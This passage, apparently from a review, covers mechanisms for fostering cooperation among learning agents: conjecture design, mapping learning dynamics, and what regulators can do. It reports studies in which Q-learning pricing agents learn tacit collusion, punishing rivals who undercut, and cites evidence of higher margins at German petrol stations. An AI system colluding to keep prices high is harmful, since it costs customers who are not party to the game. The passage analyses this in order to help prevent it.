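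*Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games* (2026) also turned a trained planner into readable rules, this time for dividing a resource according to how much is left and how many neighbours a player has. Because the players were simulated imitators, theory could in principle check such rules, which it cannot yet do for human players.

### Designing what players believe

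A coordinator can also change what players expect of each other without changing payoffs or links. In *Steering Noncooperative Games Through Conjecture Design* (2025), Morri, Le Cadre and colleagues call such an expectation a *conjecture*, a rule that predicts the other player's action for each action a player might take.

In one of their examples, two players share a resource of size K. A player who takes x while the other takes y earns ln x + ln(K − x − y). If K = 12, selfish players take 4 each, although both would be better off if each took 3. The coordinator has each player believe that the other will take the same amount as it does. Each player then maximizes ln x + ln(12 − 2x) and takes 3, so both beliefs turn out to be correct.

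Morri and colleagues also began with theorems and then turned to examples. They prove that suitable conjectures exist under fairly mild conditions on the payoffs. They also prove that players who use these conjectures will choose the coordinator's target, provided that the payoff each player expects has no flat points other than its maximum.

The guarantee holds only while players accept the conjectures. A player who takes 4.5 while the other still takes 3 earns 3.01 instead of 2.89, and learns that the conjecture was false. Subjective embedded equilibria, discussed earlier, have the same weakness. Morri and colleagues acknowledge that players may not trust a central coordinator, and they offer a version in which the coordinator gives each player only a target payoff. Making the conjectures true, for example by enforcing equal shares, would be more robust.

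### Joining the two traditions

These cases reflect a division that Barfuss, Flack and colleagues describe in *Collective cooperative intelligence* (2025). Complex systems researchers try to understand cooperation before improving it, while those who build learning agents usually improve it first and explain it later. Barfuss and colleagues propose combining the two approaches by replacing a learning algorithm with equations for its average behaviour. A designer can solve these equations from many starting points with little computation and map where the learners end up.

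One example is a public goods game between two agents whose environment can collapse. Each defector raises the chance of collapse by 10 percentage points, and recovery is slow. Starting from 250 random strategies, the agents always ended up defecting when the discount factor was below 0.7 and always ended up cooperating when it was above 0.85. Between those values, the outcome depended on their starting strategies.

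The map is more useful when the discount factor changes during learning. As the discount factor rose slowly, the agents switched from defection to cooperation at about 0.83. When it fell again, they kept cooperating until about 0.7. Starting cooperation therefore takes more patience than maintaining it, which an ordinary stability condition would not show. A temporary increase in the discount factor might be enough to move a group out of defection for good.

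In the same example, some agents near the boundary hardly changed for more than 200 steps and then moved to very different outcomes, so a designer who stopped the experiment too soon would have reported the wrong result. Barfuss and colleagues expect similar effects in large systems of learning agents, but when these effects occur is still an open question. So far, this work is more a plan for designing mechanisms than a set of successful designs.

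### When cooperation harms other people

All these procedures are based on the assumption that cooperation is good, but it can harm people outside the game, whose losses aren't included in the payoffs. For example, when two firms cooperate by keeping their prices high, their customers pay more. A designer should therefore count the effects on outsiders before choosing a mechanism. In the running example, each cooperative move creates a net gain of 2 for the players. If each move also harms outsiders by more than 2, a mechanism that guarantees cooperation does more harm than good.

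*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) showed that simple learning agents can learn to collude without being programmed to and without communicating. Q-learners repeatedly set prices in a simulated market, with 1,000 sessions for each set of conditions. They typically settled on prices well above the competitive level and somewhat below the monopoly level. If one agent cut its price, the others punished it for a limited time and then gradually returned to the old price. Collusion weakened as the number of firms rose, but it was still substantial with three or four.

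The punishments matter because high prices alone do not prove collusion. In an earlier study by Waltman and Kaymak, Q-learners without memory restricted output even more than those with memory, although they could not punish anyone. The memoryless learners had probably failed to learn the best strategy, like the learners in the pseudo-equilibrium described above. Firms would soon replace software that made such mistakes, but would have no reason to replace software that colluded successfully.

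Calvano and colleagues note that their agents needed hundreds of thousands of repetitions to finish learning, although prices began to rise much earlier. The simulations therefore don't show how quickly collusion would appear in a real market.

The best evidence from a real market is *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2024), by Assad, Clark and colleagues, which studied German petrol stations after pricing software became widely available in 2017. The researchers did not know which stations had adopted the software, so they inferred adoption from sudden changes in pricing patterns. Because stations choose whether to adopt, and those that do may differ from the rest, the researchers used adoption decisions at the level of company headquarters to estimate the effect.

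Margins rose only at stations with competitors. If the software had simply been better at setting prices, stations without competitors should have gained too. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if all of them adopted the software. A 2024 webinar summary from the Marketing Science Institute puts that increase at 30%.

This pattern is consistent with algorithms learning to collude, but does not prove it. Assad and colleagues inferred adoption from prices and did not observe the software. Two of them, Clark and Ershov (2023), also discuss the possibility that competitors coordinate through a shared software supplier. That would call for a different remedy, because a regulator could act against the supplier.

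In this case, the theory came later. In 2020, Calvano and colleagues thought analytical results on such learners were out of reach. Five years later, Bertrand and colleagues, including Calvano, published a proof that Q-learners with a shared table can learn win-stay, lose-shift. They hoped that understanding how learners come to collude would help regulators.

### Using the conditions in reverse

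To prevent collusion, a regulator can try to make the conditions for cooperation fail. Suppose k firms share a profit of 1 equally while prices are high. A firm that slightly undercuts the others takes the whole profit, and a price war leaves everyone with nothing. In the notation of the four payoffs, T = 1, R = 1/k and P = 0, so grim trigger sustains high prices only if

$$\delta \;\ge\; 1-\frac{1}{k}$$

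The threshold is 0.5 for two firms, 0.75 for four and 0.9 for ten. If rivals need n rounds to react, δⁿ has to reach the same threshold. With two firms and δ = 0.9, a delay of seven rounds makes undercutting profitable.

| Quantity | To sustain cooperation | To prevent collusion | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visibility | show past behaviour | delay rivals' access to prices | customers need current prices |
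| Group size | keep groups small | admit more competitors | small local markets may support only a few |
| Gain from defecting | fine defectors | steer customers to the cheapest seller | someone must control how customers search |
| Learning | start with optimistic estimates and explore little | do the opposite | firms rarely disclose their software |

Some of these changes guarantee more than others. The inequality above is a *necessary* condition, so if it fails, steady collusion at the high price is not an equilibrium for selfish firms under any strategy. Bertrand and colleagues' starting conditions are only *sufficient*. Learners that meet them will come to cooperate, but other learners may too. A rule against optimistic starting estimates would therefore block one way of reaching cooperation but not others.

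Even the necessary condition does not guarantee low prices, because learners can keep prices high by mistake. A regulator with access to the software could check whether high prices are a mistake by running the test described earlier, in which one agent is made to cut its price. If the cut raises that agent's long-run profit, the agents have missed a better strategy, and more exploration might be enough to bring prices down. The distinction also matters legally, since competition law mostly targets explicit agreements and these agents make none.

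### One framework or many theorems?

Separate theorems for narrow settings may be more useful to designers than the single framework Mu and colleagues called for.

A theorem that covers many situations has to assume little about each, so it often establishes little. The folk theorem applies to almost every repeated game but doesn't select an outcome. The threshold for win-stay, lose-shift applies to far fewer games, but it gives the designer a specific number. Details can also reverse a result, as shown by the earlier findings on network size in Gathering and Wolfpack and on information in two-state games. A framework that included all these details might be as complicated as the list of separate theorems.

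In Geng and colleagues' model, tit-for-tat is never stable when agents learn one move at a time. They also let agents choose among 100 ready-made strategies, with b = 5 and c = 1. The population then moved from always-defect through tit-for-tat to generous tit-for-tat, and then cycled endlessly among generous tit-for-tat, unconditional cooperation and a strategy that does the opposite of tit-for-tat. Cooperation stayed close to 100% throughout the cycle. A test for stable strategies would miss this outcome, since no single strategy lasts.

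Separate theorems are hard to compare. A designer choosing between showing reputations and lengthening relationships needs the condition for each under the same assumptions about the learners. Geng and colleagues' test provides such conditions for several mechanisms, which is why the quantities in the first table could be substituted for one another.

A common framework can also show that the same advice works for different reasons. In evolutionary models, sparse networks help because cooperators cluster together. Geng and colleagues' Q-learners also cooperated sooner in sparse networks, apparently because each agent had fewer interactions to learn from, which made its updates noisier. Smaller batches also make updates noisier, so they could have the same effect, but a designer would not learn this from the evolutionary theorem alone.

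Another possible answer is to build general agents. In *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind*, Kleiman-Weiner et al. (2025) built one that reciprocates directly in repeated games and through reputation when others can observe single encounters. In simulated evolution, it sustained cooperation across a wider range of environments and error rates than earlier strategies. This suggests one model can cover several mechanisms, though the evidence comes from simulations rather than a proof.

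Theory offers stronger support for a shared method than for a single law of cooperation. The Bellman equations are the same for every mechanism, but the inequalities they produce are specific to each. Barfuss and colleagues list as an open problem which details of a learning algorithm matter for the group. Until that is known, a designer who changes the algorithm has to derive these inequalities again.
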